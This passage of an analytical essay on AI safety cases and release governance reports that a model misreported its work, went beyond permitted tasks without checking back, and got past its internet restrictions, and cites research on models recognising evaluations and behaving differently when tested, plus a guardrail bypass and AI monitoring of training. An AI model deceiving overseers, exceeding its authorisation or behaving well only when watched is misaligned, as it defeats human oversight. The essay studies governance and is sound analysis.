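To argue that the model meets the objective, the developer then breaks that claim into smaller ones. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, or that it is trustworthy even though it could cause one. For much more powerful systems, the developer might rely on the judgment of AI advisers that have earned credibility. Buhl and colleagues' sketch uses the first argument. Experts work out which abilities a model would need to cause each kind of disaster, and the developer claims that this model lacks them.

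Each of the smaller claims needs supporting evidence, such as test results, reports from outside testers and forecasts of how much users could improve the model. A reviewer looks for gaps, and a board or regulator then decides. Everyone assumes the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. If the developer tested a chatbot but plans to release a version that can also run code, the reviewer can reject the case because a step is missing, without having to show that the code would hurt anyone.

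To be 95 per cent sure from experience alone that a yearly risk is below 1 in 10 million, you would need about 30 million years of use without an accident. The case for meeting such an objective therefore has to rest almost entirely on argument. In its sketches of safety cases, Anthropic hoped for a bound on the probability of catastrophe but thought a mathematical guarantee was probably infeasible. The simplest argument, that a model is unable to do harm, is also getting harder to make for models such as Anthropic's, which succeed at most of the company's quick tests for biological risk.

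### What the AI versions leave out

Feakins and colleagues object that AI researchers have borrowed the safety case without most of the practice that supports it in other industries. Engineers in those industries start the safety case when they start the design. They identify hazards, decide how much risk is acceptable, change the design to reduce it, and keep the document up to date until the system is retired. AI researchers have mostly written about whether to release a finished model. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not because tests ended without a crash.

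They also find gaps in the arguments themselves. A template from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, but no argument for why that evidence is enough. A reviewer of such a case again has to weigh her opinion against the developer's. If nothing useful carries over from the older industries, their success with safety cases is no reason to expect success in AI.

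This criticism partly supports the premise. A reviewer can assess a safety case without a rule for every part, but she still needs accepted ways to identify hazards and some agreement about how much risk is too much. Without them, two careful reviewers could reach opposite verdicts on the same safety case, as the ethics boards did with the same medical study.

Feakins and colleagues are less convincing when they criticise Clymer and colleagues for suggesting that arguments could develop into standards. They object that safety cases are supposed to stay flexible. But American reactor reviewers judged designs one at a time for years and then turned many of those judgements into general criteria, which is roughly what Clymer and colleagues suggest.

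On 28 September 2026, OpenAI took up part of the criticism in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding good results. This would move the decision to a point where the developer can still change the model. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and the investigation of incidents of model misbehaviour.

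OpenAI would like such documents to become full safety cases, but calls this an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because models change in unexpected ways as they become more capable. The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure that the plan would be enough, but thought that carrying it out in full would put the industry far ahead of current practice. By November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that a model needed a safety review before each new stage. Nobody outside the company has a standard for judging the quality of those cases.

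### Who would write the rules

Three proposals from 2026 would give outsiders a role in setting or checking the rules, and they differ in how much they would leave to the industry.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed "independent verification organisations" to audit how they manage risk. A new office in the Commerce Department would oversee the system. The bill specifies which catastrophes it covers, such as a single incident with at least 50 deaths or serious injuries. In such schemes, the government sets the outcome it wants and relies on the verifiers for much of the technical detail, on the theory that they understand AI better than legislators do and can update their methods faster. The bill had not become law as of September, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it by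 early January 2027.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September, and Senator McNerney's office says it takes effect on 1 January. Lawmakers had weakened the bill a great deal before he signed it. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves earlier drafts in which private bodies would have certified models and courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, contains neither provision.

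Under the signed law, a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide who qualifies as a verifier. Applicants propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, which may produce some common standards. No developer has to hire a verifier, and a court can treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive. According to CIO Dive, a companion law creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. California will therefore have official criteria for verifiers and auditors before it has any for the AI models they assess.

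Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed the third plan in July. He wanted a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which is funded by the industry and regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. As TechCentral describes it, developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Once the tests had proved effective, models would have to pass them to be sold in the United States. Independent technical experts would hold most of the board seats.

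The government's part of this plan has since stalled. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by The Information, says the White House drafted an order to create a joint public-private body but stopped pushing for it after the heads of Meta and Nvidia objected. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

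Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (September 2026). They hope to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for outside testing and incident reporting, and accredit auditors. Its founders had not yet settled whether it would test models itself or which companies would have to take part. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). TechCentral quotes Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US communications regulator, as saying, "Voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard." Wheeler has argued that comparable international bodies worked because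 non-compliance carried real penalties.

The companies have also been slow to set specific numbers. OpenAI has proposed that all developers be required to show that their safeguards work before their models exceed agreed levels of ability, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary from December. The proposal leaves open where the first level lies and what would count as passing the check.

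The main objection to these schemes is that a verifier whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes this argument and favors compulsory insurance instead, because an insurer loses its own capital if it misjudges the risk. The article mistakenly treats SB 813 as having failed, but its argument applies to the law that passed. California lets developers pay verifiers at market rates as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result, but a verifier who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

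Control over information can affect an evaluator's independence as much as payment can. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions that relied on private information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

The conflict gets worse if the same organisation also writes the rules, because it can then make them easy to meet rather than risk being caught ignoring them. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) therefore proposes separating inspection from rule-writing. AI companies could pay for shared testing equipment, but not for the work of defining "safe" or "tested". *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests adding a nonprofit to audit the auditors, with standards that the government approves.

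That separation seems right, but it doesn't solve the problem of expertise. The people who know best how to measure frontier models mostly work for the companies that build them or depend on those companies for access. Reactor makers had the same advantage in expertise when they got the temperature margins removed from one of the government's nuclear criteria.

ARI would let developers advise on the standards, but a federal regulator would write them and could not lower the level of protection later. ARI thinks there is no healthy market in verifiers yet, so government examiners would do all the work at first. Under its blueprint, if there is a dispute about whether a safeguard is good enough before numerical limits have been agreed, the developer should stop until the dispute is resolved. This rule could bind a company without a numerical limit such as 40 hours, but the regulator would have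 to decide who is entitled to raise a dispute, or a single stubborn examiner could hold up a model indefinitely.

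## Who can stop an AI release today

If a developer has to stop whenever someone disputes its safeguards, whoever may raise the dispute has a great deal of power. AI companies already employ people who object to releases, and what those people can do about it depends on which of four powers they hold:

- to advise, by making a recommendation to whoever decides
- to delay, by holding a release until someone has answered a question
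- to refuse, so that the release does not happen
- to overrule a refusal and release anyway

NASA's technical authorities could refuse a waiver, and only someone above them could overrule the refusal. The early reactor committee could only advise. A chief executive can always decide not to sell the company's own product, so such a refusal is little evidence of what the company's safety staff have the power to do.

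### OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets out the steps before a release. Staff test the model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model has reached a threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report, which explains how the company would prevent severe harm and how much risk would remain. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel drawn from different parts of the company. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk.

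The group therefore only advises, and it can't delay a release for long, because OpenAI states that leadership may decide without it and that the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who has the final say within the group. The group makes one decision itself, which is whether the framework covers a model in unclear cases. This prevents a product team from simply declaring its model exempt, but it doesn't give the group control over the outcome of the process.

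At OpenAI, the power to overrule the chief executive and refuse a release belongs to the board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee can demand reports, reverse leadership's decisions and order a different course. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said that the committee could also delay a release until safety concerns were resolved.

The committee's members also have an obligation imposed from outside the company. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure as a public benefit corporation, they required its directors to consider only the company's mission when making safety decisions, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). OpenAI can't remove that duty by publishing a new framework, so the committee has some of the protection that federal rules give an ethics board. But the duty to ignore profit when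 making decisions doesn't require the committee to take up a case that the safety staff have lost.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a commitment to its official framework under California law not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, unless further safeguards reduce that risk. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues caution that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. OpenAI also decides which risks are acceptable, under the 2025 decision-making rules.

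Those rules may not last, because OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI denies this. In November OpenAI wrote that its safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. That sounds looser than the 2025 framework, which sent every covered release to the group, although the new statement also applies to training and to use inside the company.

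OpenAI's staff have more power to delay training than to delay releases. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the safety, security and research teams are supposed to pause the activity under the 30-minute rule for serious security alerts.

OpenAI has since built Control Room, which can stop any research task within 35 seconds. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, each task in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety justification, and if Control Room fails, the models stop answering until it recovers. Another AI model monitors the training of every frontier model and can order a stop, a power the Safety Advisory Group does not have over releases.

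### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who oversees its safety framework. Under version 2.2 of that framework, from May 2025, the officer's duties included approving training and deployment decisions, and the officer and the chief executive together made "the ultimate determination" about a model. The officer could refuse a release if both had to agree, but could only advise if the chief executive's view prevailed. Stelling and colleagues could not tell from the policy whether the officer was supposed to make the decisions or challenge them.

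Anthropic's board approved changes to the policy and received the reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards. Before deploying a model, Anthropic also showed the decision and the report behind it to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. Receiving a report did not mean that either body had to approve it. Employees could anonymously tell the officer if they thought the company was breaking its policy. Anthropic replaced version 2.2 in February 2026, so these powers may have changed.

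The second version of Google DeepMind's framework listed three internal councils that might review a model, but the third refers only to an "appropriate governance function". The councils may well still meet, but an outsider no longer knows which body's approval to ask about.

| Power | OpenAI, 2025 framework | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Google DeepMind, third version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Safety Advisory Group | Internal teams and outside experts, at the company's discretion | Unnamed body |
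| Delay | Chief executive or board committee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Unnamed body |
| Refuse | Chief executive or board committee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Unnamed body |
| Overrule a refusal | Board committee | Unclear | Unclear |

None of the three companies clearly gives a safety reviewer below the executive level the power to refuse a release. Anthropic's officer comes closest.

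### How the twelve frameworks scored

In a study that first appeared in December 2025, Stelling and colleagues measured how much independent oversight companies had promised. They drew 65 weighted criteria from established practices in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They then scored each of the twelve frameworks from 0 to 100 per cent on every criterion, giving a firm promise a higher score than a statement that the company "may" do something. One researcher first scored the governance criteria and another scored the rest, and two more checked the results for consistency.

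Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18. The results on oversight varied widely:

| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Highest of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance overall | 49% | 35% | 12% | 49% |
| Executive risk officer | 75% | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| Board-level risk committee | 25% | 90% | 10% or less | 90% |
| Staff who can challenge management | 25% | 50% | 10% or less | 50% |
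| Internal audit | 25% | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| Promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, which checks whether a company has followed its own process. Without it, a company could skip a step before a release without anyone noticing. Anthropic had promised outside reviews roughly once a year of whether it had followed its procedures, but not of whether its decisions were sound.

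The study acknowledges the limits of scoring published documents. A company may do more or less than it promises. xAI, for example, committed to sharing test results and then released Grok 4 without the customary report on the model. The scores also reward a company for having a process without testing whether the process is any good. The study discloses that SaferAI, where its authors worked, had helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third.

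The scores' biggest limitation here is that a high score doesn't require any power to stop a release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group earned 90 per cent as an advisory committee, although the chief executive can ignore its advice. Six companies scored 75 per cent for their rules on release decisions because they stated clearly who decides and on what basis, which a company can do even if its chief executive decides. The scores are useful evidence of which companies have promised an independent check, but not of whether anyone has used one to stop a model.

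### Anthropic's promise to pause

A company can also bind itself in advance by promising to pause if its safeguards fall short. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more capable models if that happened, though its wording on models already in use was weaker. But if a competitor went ahead without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic said it might lower its own, reasoning that this would add little to the total risk. It would then have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to act.

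Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic explained the change at length, and Stelling and colleagues contrast this with unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind.

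One argument for the change is that rigid commitments can distort risk assessment. If finding a model dangerous automatically stops the company, everyone involved in the assessment has a reason not to reach that conclusion. NASA's managers had such a reason when they declined to class the October 2002 foam strike as an anomaly.

But the change also takes away some of a safety reviewer's power. Under the old promise, she could argue that the safeguards weren't ready and that the company had already agreed to stop in that case. Now a manager can answer that a rival is close behind. She can't test that claim in a laboratory, and the manager probably knows more about it than she does.

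### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Internal tests had found that the model deceived people more than its predecessor did. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

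Jain described a trade-off. The new model was less "lazy" than its predecessor, meaning it was less likely to give up on a hard task. But a model that keeps trying might also try things it shouldn't, so somebody had to decide whether the improvement was worth the extra risk.

OpenAI has not published a pass mark for either problem. Its 2025 framework mentions following instructions and showing little sign of deception as things the company might want to establish about a model, but gives no numbers. The comparison with the previous model supplied a rough standard, since a company can require that a new model be no more deceptive than the old one. That doesn't settle how much worse is too much, or whether the old model was good enough.

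A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had released a model that crossed a published threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in the company's framework. The threshold required stronger safeguards, which OpenAI added, but did not require it to withhold the model. The two decisions are therefore consistent, but the existence of a written rule explains little about which model OpenAI stopped, since it withheld the later one for missing an unpublished bar.

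It is much harder to establish who stopped the release. Press accounts attribute the decision to OpenAI, and in November OpenAI wrote only that "we" were holding the model back. The 2025 rules gave the decision to Sam Altman, the chief executive, or someone he had designated. Jain may have been that person, or may have been explaining Altman's decision.

According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, researchers flagged the behaviour before the company abandoned the launch. This suggests that management responded to the researchers' concerns, but it doesn't show that management had to, or that any manager wanted to release the model after seeing the results. A model that misreports its own work is also a poor product, so the product team may have been just as unhappy with it.

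OpenAI had other reasons for caution, so Altman, its chief executive, may not have needed much persuading. The company had stopped training and testing its most capable models after one of them got past its internet restrictions on 20 September, and the halt lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Altman had recently called for slower AI development. The Senate was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, and Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports.

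The timing was awkward for OpenAI, because its annual developer conference was about to begin and Anthropic launched a new model on the day the news came out. OpenAI still gave up the product because of a judgement about alignment, which it had failed to do with GPT-4o in April 2025. The evidence was better this time because it came from tests rather than a feeling that something was off. But in both cases management made the final decision, and the safety staff's influence depended on whether management listened.

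### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government has gone further and stopped a company from offering a model it had already released. In June 2026 it restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but later rescinded the order.

The White House had already intervened once that year, when it refused to let Anthropic give more companies access to Mythos, an earlier model with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic wanted the companies to use it to find and fix weaknesses in their software. thezvi writes in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* that it was unclear whether the government had the legal power to do this, but that Anthropic complied. It was also unclear what would have happened if the company had gone ahead.

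In June, President Trump signed an executive order on cybersecurity and AI that set up a testing programme for frontier models. The programme was nominally voluntary, but the policy writer Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that it was really a licensing system. The administration soon revoked public access to Fable and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies.

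Ball says the government's reason was fears about security. He accepts that those fears were legitimate and that something had to be done about the catastrophic risks of frontier AI. thezvi had described the danger behind the earlier refusal as a period when attackers would have the advantage and defenders would need a head start.

Ball complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. He predicted that officials would refuse every request until they had a standard they were comfortable with, and that they might keep that standard classified. He also doubted that they could write a good one. The staff of the government's centre for AI standards had reportedly been under an order to stop work for much of the crisis, and officials had dismissed within days a new director who had experience at two AI companies.

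Ball is not a neutral observer. He worked in the Trump White House and contributed to its AI strategy. His article begins by disclaiming any connection with OpenAI's views, which suggests a tie to the company, whose own model was under restriction. But ARI, which wants much stricter regulation than most AI companies do, also objects to the administration's unspecified criteria, so the complaint doesn't depend on Ball's interests.

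In the NASA example, the manager with the weak fitting knew that he could thicken it until it carried 140 kilonewtons, whereas Anthropic had no such figure. Developers recover much of a model's cost in the first few months after release, according to Ball, so even a temporary refusal can be very expensive if it states no remedy.

Without criteria, outsiders also can't check the motive for a refusal. The European Union had been pressing Anthropic to give European firms access to Mythos, and thezvi wondered whether the White House was worried about security or was punishing the Europeans. If there had been a published requirement, officials would have had to show how Anthropic had failed to meet it, though they could still have had a political motive.

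Ball's prediction was too strong. The government rescinded the order even though there is still no public threshold for a model to meet. Without a standard, officials were evidently free to reverse their June refusal without explaining what had changed.

Ball also argues that companies learn how to make models safe by releasing them. "You cannot purely think your way to safety," he writes, and he thinks Anthropic could have improved Fable's guardrails quickly once many people were using them. Teller held nearly the opposite view, that a reactor's trials had to be on paper. Ball is probably right about filters that block harmless requests, because users will find those within hours. He is less convincing about a model that might enable a major cyberattack, which is the kind of mistake Teller didn't want anyone to have to learn from.

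### Authority, discretion or agreement

The Fable order is the clearer of the two cases. Anthropic had released the model, so it wanted people to use it, but the government stopped it. The order bound an unwilling developer without a codified standard, which contradicts the assumption that only standards can make such decisions binding.

But political officials made that decision at their own discretion. Nothing suggests that an independent technical reviewer had the power to refuse, and the government's own experts seem to have been little involved for much of the time. Unlike these officials, NASA's technical authorities have a defined scope, a known route of appeal and a duty to judge against requirements that other people can read.

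The evidence on GPT-6.1 Astra fits either discretion by OpenAI's leadership or agreement between leadership and safety staff. It also fits a real veto by Jain's team, but no published evidence distinguishes a veto from advice that management willingly took.

A disagreement would distinguish them. When NASA brought Starliner home empty, everyone could see that the decision had bound somebody, because Boeing had publicly backed the capsule. For an AI release, the useful record would contain:

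- the criteria as they stood before anyone ran the tests
- the safety staff's recommendation, dated before the final decision
- the product team's recommendation
- the name of whoever decided, and whether the rules allowed that person to ignore the safety staff
- the name of whoever accepted the risk, if the model went out over an objection

Safety staff have authority over a release if they can refuse it against the product team's recommendation and leadership has no power to overrule them. If leadership can overrule them but chooses not to, the release is stopped at leadership's discretion. If both teams recommend waiting, their agreement doesn't show who has the final say. One case is not enough to establish a pattern, because a chief executive might respect a refusal in a quiet month and overrule the next one before a big launch.

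OpenAI may already have much of this record. In its 2025 framework, it promised to document the reports that go to the Safety Advisory Group, along with the group's decision and reasoning, and to let employees request a summary. It also promised to publish its reasoning for major deployments. That promise doesn't cover models that are never released, so the public may learn least about the cases in which safety staff had the most influence.

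Outsiders may also get some of the documents through a lawsuit. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as alleging an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". To prove that in court, he would need evidence of what happened inside the company when safety staff objected.

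## Whether a contested technical judgement can bind

Even a complete record of a safety objection would not show whether the company should have obeyed it. People often have to obey disputed decisions. The US Supreme Court has settled many cases by five votes to four, and the losing side must comply even though four equally qualified judges agreed with it. So even if the lack of standards makes an AI safety reviewer's judgement one disputed opinion among several, that alone does not excuse the company from obeying it.

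### Being right and being entitled to decide

Someone has epistemic authority if she is likely enough to be right that others have good reason to believe her. She has practical authority if she is entitled to decide, so that others should do as she says whatever they believe. A weather forecaster has only epistemic authority, since you can leave your umbrella at home even if she forecasts rain. An air traffic controller who tells a pilot to wait has practical authority, and the pilot normally waits even if he thinks the runway is clear.

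The premise about disputed opinions concerns epistemic authority, but the conclusion concerns practical authority. To get from one to the other, you have to assume that people should have to follow a decision only if the person who made it can show that she is right.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz set a different test in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argued that one person normally has legitimate authority over another if the person subject to it would better follow the reasons that already apply to him by accepting the other's instructions than by deciding for himself. The instructions then replace his own weighing of those reasons. A product manager who weighs a reviewer's refusal against revenue and the launch date is therefore treating it as advice.

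Raz used the example of an arbitrator. Two people who can't agree take their dispute to her, and she should decide it on its merits. Once she has decided, they can't reopen the merits, even if both still think she got it wrong, because otherwise there would have been no point in going to her.

By this test, a safety reviewer doesn't have to know more than the product manager. The manager may be the better engineer and still make worse release decisions because he has promised a date or his bonus depends on the launch. The reviewer can also be wrong in some cases, as long as the manager would do better overall by following her decisions than by making his own.

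Without standards, it is hard to tell whether a product manager would do better by following a safety reviewer's judgement than his own. Nobody has published a record comparing the two over many AI releases, and the GPT-4o update is only one case. But there is no record showing that the manager's judgement is better either, and the company has to give the decision to someone. Raz's test is about who ought to have authority, but in practice a reviewer also needs someone at the top of the company to delegate it to her.

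Raz also distinguished great mistakes from clear ones. The answer to a long sum may be out by thousands without your noticing unless you redo the sum. But if exactly one of the numbers has a fraction and the answer is a whole number, you can see that it is wrong, even if the error is small. Raz left open whether people must obey an authority that is clearly wrong, but he pointed out that an exception for clear mistakes wouldn't defeat the purpose of having an authority. An AI company could use the same exception for appeals. An executive could then overturn a refusal without repeating the assessment if the reviewer had tested the wrong version of the model.

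### Questions that science cannot answer

Better research may not end these disputes. In *Science and trans-science*, the physicist Alvin Weinberg (1972) argued that some questions of fact will stay open however good the research is. He called a question trans-scientific if people can state it in the language of science but can't answer it with science.

His main example was low-level radiation. Standard-setting bodies had accepted a yearly dose of about 150 millirems for groups of the public. If the effect of radiation is proportional to the dose, that dose would raise the mutation rate in mice by half a per cent. Researchers would need about 8 billion mice to check this directly with 95 per cent confidence, or 195 million with 60 per cent confidence.

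Weinberg thought the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident was trans-scientific too. Engineers could combine the failure rates of the parts to estimate it at, say, 1 in 10 million per reactor per year, but they couldn't prove they had thought of every way the reactor might fail. To measure such a rate, someone would have to build perhaps 1,000 reactors and run them for 10,000 years.

He also used the word for predictions of what a particular person will do, because people vary too much, and for questions of value, which no experiment can answer. One reader objected in a letter to the journal, also headed *Science and Trans-Science*, that Weinberg had mixed together questions that science can never answer and questions that it can't answer yet. In AI, people who think that binding authority is premature assume that the important questions are ones that science can't answer yet. Some of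 them are, because researchers can build better tests. But whether someone will use a model to attack a power grid depends partly on what a few individuals decide, and better tests of the model won't reveal that.

Engineers make binding decisions even when their knowledge is incomplete. An engineer who doesn't know how a new alloy will slowly deform under load makes the part thicker. Weinberg called the skill of deciding well on incomplete data "engineering judgement", but he also expected experts to admit where their science ended. He complained that neither side in the bitter argument over low-level radiation was quite willing to say that nobody could resolve the question.

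### What people disagree about when they disagree about a model

Disputes over AI releases usually combine disagreements about what a test measured, what the result implies for real use, and how much risk is acceptable. A technical expert has a different standing in each. The government's restriction of Fable 5 in June 2026 involved all three.

The government acted after someone found a way round the model's guardrails. Officials feared that attackers could do the same and use the model for cyberattacks, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Technical experts can settle whether the method works, how often, and which requests it unlocks, because a second team can repeat the test and check. No manager or minister should overrule their answer. Experts can disagree about how to score a test, as METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show, but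 they can tell others how much the choice affects the result.

Anthropic answered that other released models could already do what the method had unlocked in Fable, and that people who defend computer systems routinely did such things. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. The dispute was about real use, specifically whether an attacker would be any better off with Fable than without it. The specialists' opinion deserves weight, but it can't establish what attackers would have done.

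It is even harder to infer a model's real behaviour from a test result when the model can recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models a mixture of records from tests and from ordinary use and asked which were which. Given one random record of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test record as more test-like 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing. Developers have since released much more capable models, which are probably no worse at this.

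Suppose a model behaves well in 1,000 tests. It may be well behaved, or it may have behaved well only because it recognised the tests. Both explanations predict the same results, so more tests of the same kind wouldn't show which is right.

Researchers can make some progress on this. In 2025, when Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal patterns that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used to recognise tests, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. But as Weinberg argued about large dams, engineers have to extrapolate unless they can test a full-scale prototype in exactly the conditions it will face. An AI company can't test a model in exactly those conditions without releasing it.

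Informed people can continue to disagree widely about AI risk even after long debate. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them forecasters with strong records. For eight weeks they debated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25 per cent to 20, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 per cent to 0.12. The two medians still differed by a factor of more than 150.

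That is a much longer-range question than whether to release a model next month, so experts may well agree more on the release. But a reviewer's estimate of a rare disaster has the same weakness. She can explain her reasons and say what would change her mind, and her estimate is probably better than a layperson's, but she can't claim the authority of someone reporting a measurement.

Technical training doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the government's standard, if applied to everyone, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". If that is true, the standard has a serious drawback, but people could still think it justified, and they don't need to know how a model works to have a view. Weinberg thought that where people don't share the same values, the decision has to be political.

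A reviewer can apply a limit that somebody else has set. If the board of an AI company decides not to accept more than a 1 per cent chance of a disaster, she can refuse a model that exceeds that limit without claiming to know what society should tolerate, but she still has to estimate the chance.

### A delay that costs $200 million

Suppose a company can delay a release for 20 weeks to strengthen its safeguards. The delay would cost $200 million and would prevent a possible $20 billion loss. It pays for itself if the chance of that loss is higher than:

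break-even chance = cost of delay ÷ (size of loss × share of the risk that the delay removes)

If a delay costs $200 million and removes all of the risk of a $20 billion loss, it is worthwhile when the chance of that loss is above 1 per cent ($200 million ÷ $20 billion). The company asks two equally qualified reviewers. One puts the chance at 0.2 per cent, which makes the expected loss $40 million, so the company should release the model. The other puts it at 4 per cent, which makes the expected loss $800 million, so the company should wait.

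When the worried reviewer and her equally good colleague disagree about whether the chance is above 1 per cent, the burden of proof decides the case without any new evidence about the model. If the company's rule is that somebody must show the chance is above 1 per cent before a release stops, the worried reviewer will lose, because she can't show it while her colleague disagrees. If the product team must show the chance is below 1 per cent, the team will lose for the same reason.

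The company might try to avoid this by averaging the estimates. The ordinary average is 2.1 per cent, which favours delay. The geometric average, which many forecasters prefer for numbers that differ by large multiples, is about 0.9 per cent, which favours release. The outcome would therefore depend on which average was used, and the manager could choose one after seeing the estimates.

The decision-maker can have good reason to follow the worried reviewer's advice even if he thinks she is probably wrong. If one of the two estimates is correct, he should delay as long as there is at least slightly more than a one-in-five chance that it is hers, because the potential loss is 100 times the loss from delaying. This is the best argument for putting the burden of proof on the product team when a mistake would be very large. The argument would be much weaker if the potential loss were only twice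 the loss from delaying.

The answer changes if the delay is less effective, or if other people would suffer most of the loss:

| Assumption | Break-even chance | Decision at 0.2% | Decision at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The delay prevents the loss | 1% | Release | Delay |
| The delay only halves the chance of the loss | 2% | Release | Delay |
| The delay prevents the loss, but the company would pay only a tenth of it | 10% | Release | Release |

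If the delay only halves the risk, the worried reviewer's estimate still supports waiting, but by a smaller margin. At the ordinary average of 2.1 per cent, the delay would save an expected $210 million and cost $200 million, a difference too small to rely on with estimates this rough.

In the last row, the company counts only its own losses. A chief executive could then accept the worried reviewer's estimate in full and still release the model, because $18 billion of the $20 billion loss would fall on people outside the company. The two would disagree only about whose losses to count.

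Whether the company should obey a reviewer's objection also depends on how often she raises false alarms. Suppose that five of 1,000 models would cause the loss if the company released them on time, and that she objects to four of those five. If she also objects to a tenth of the harmless models, or about 100, the chance that a model she objects to is dangerous is about 4 in 104, or 3.8 per cent, and obeying her does more good than harm. If she objects to half of the harmless models, the chance falls to about 4 in 500, or 0.8 per cent, and obeying her does more harm than good.

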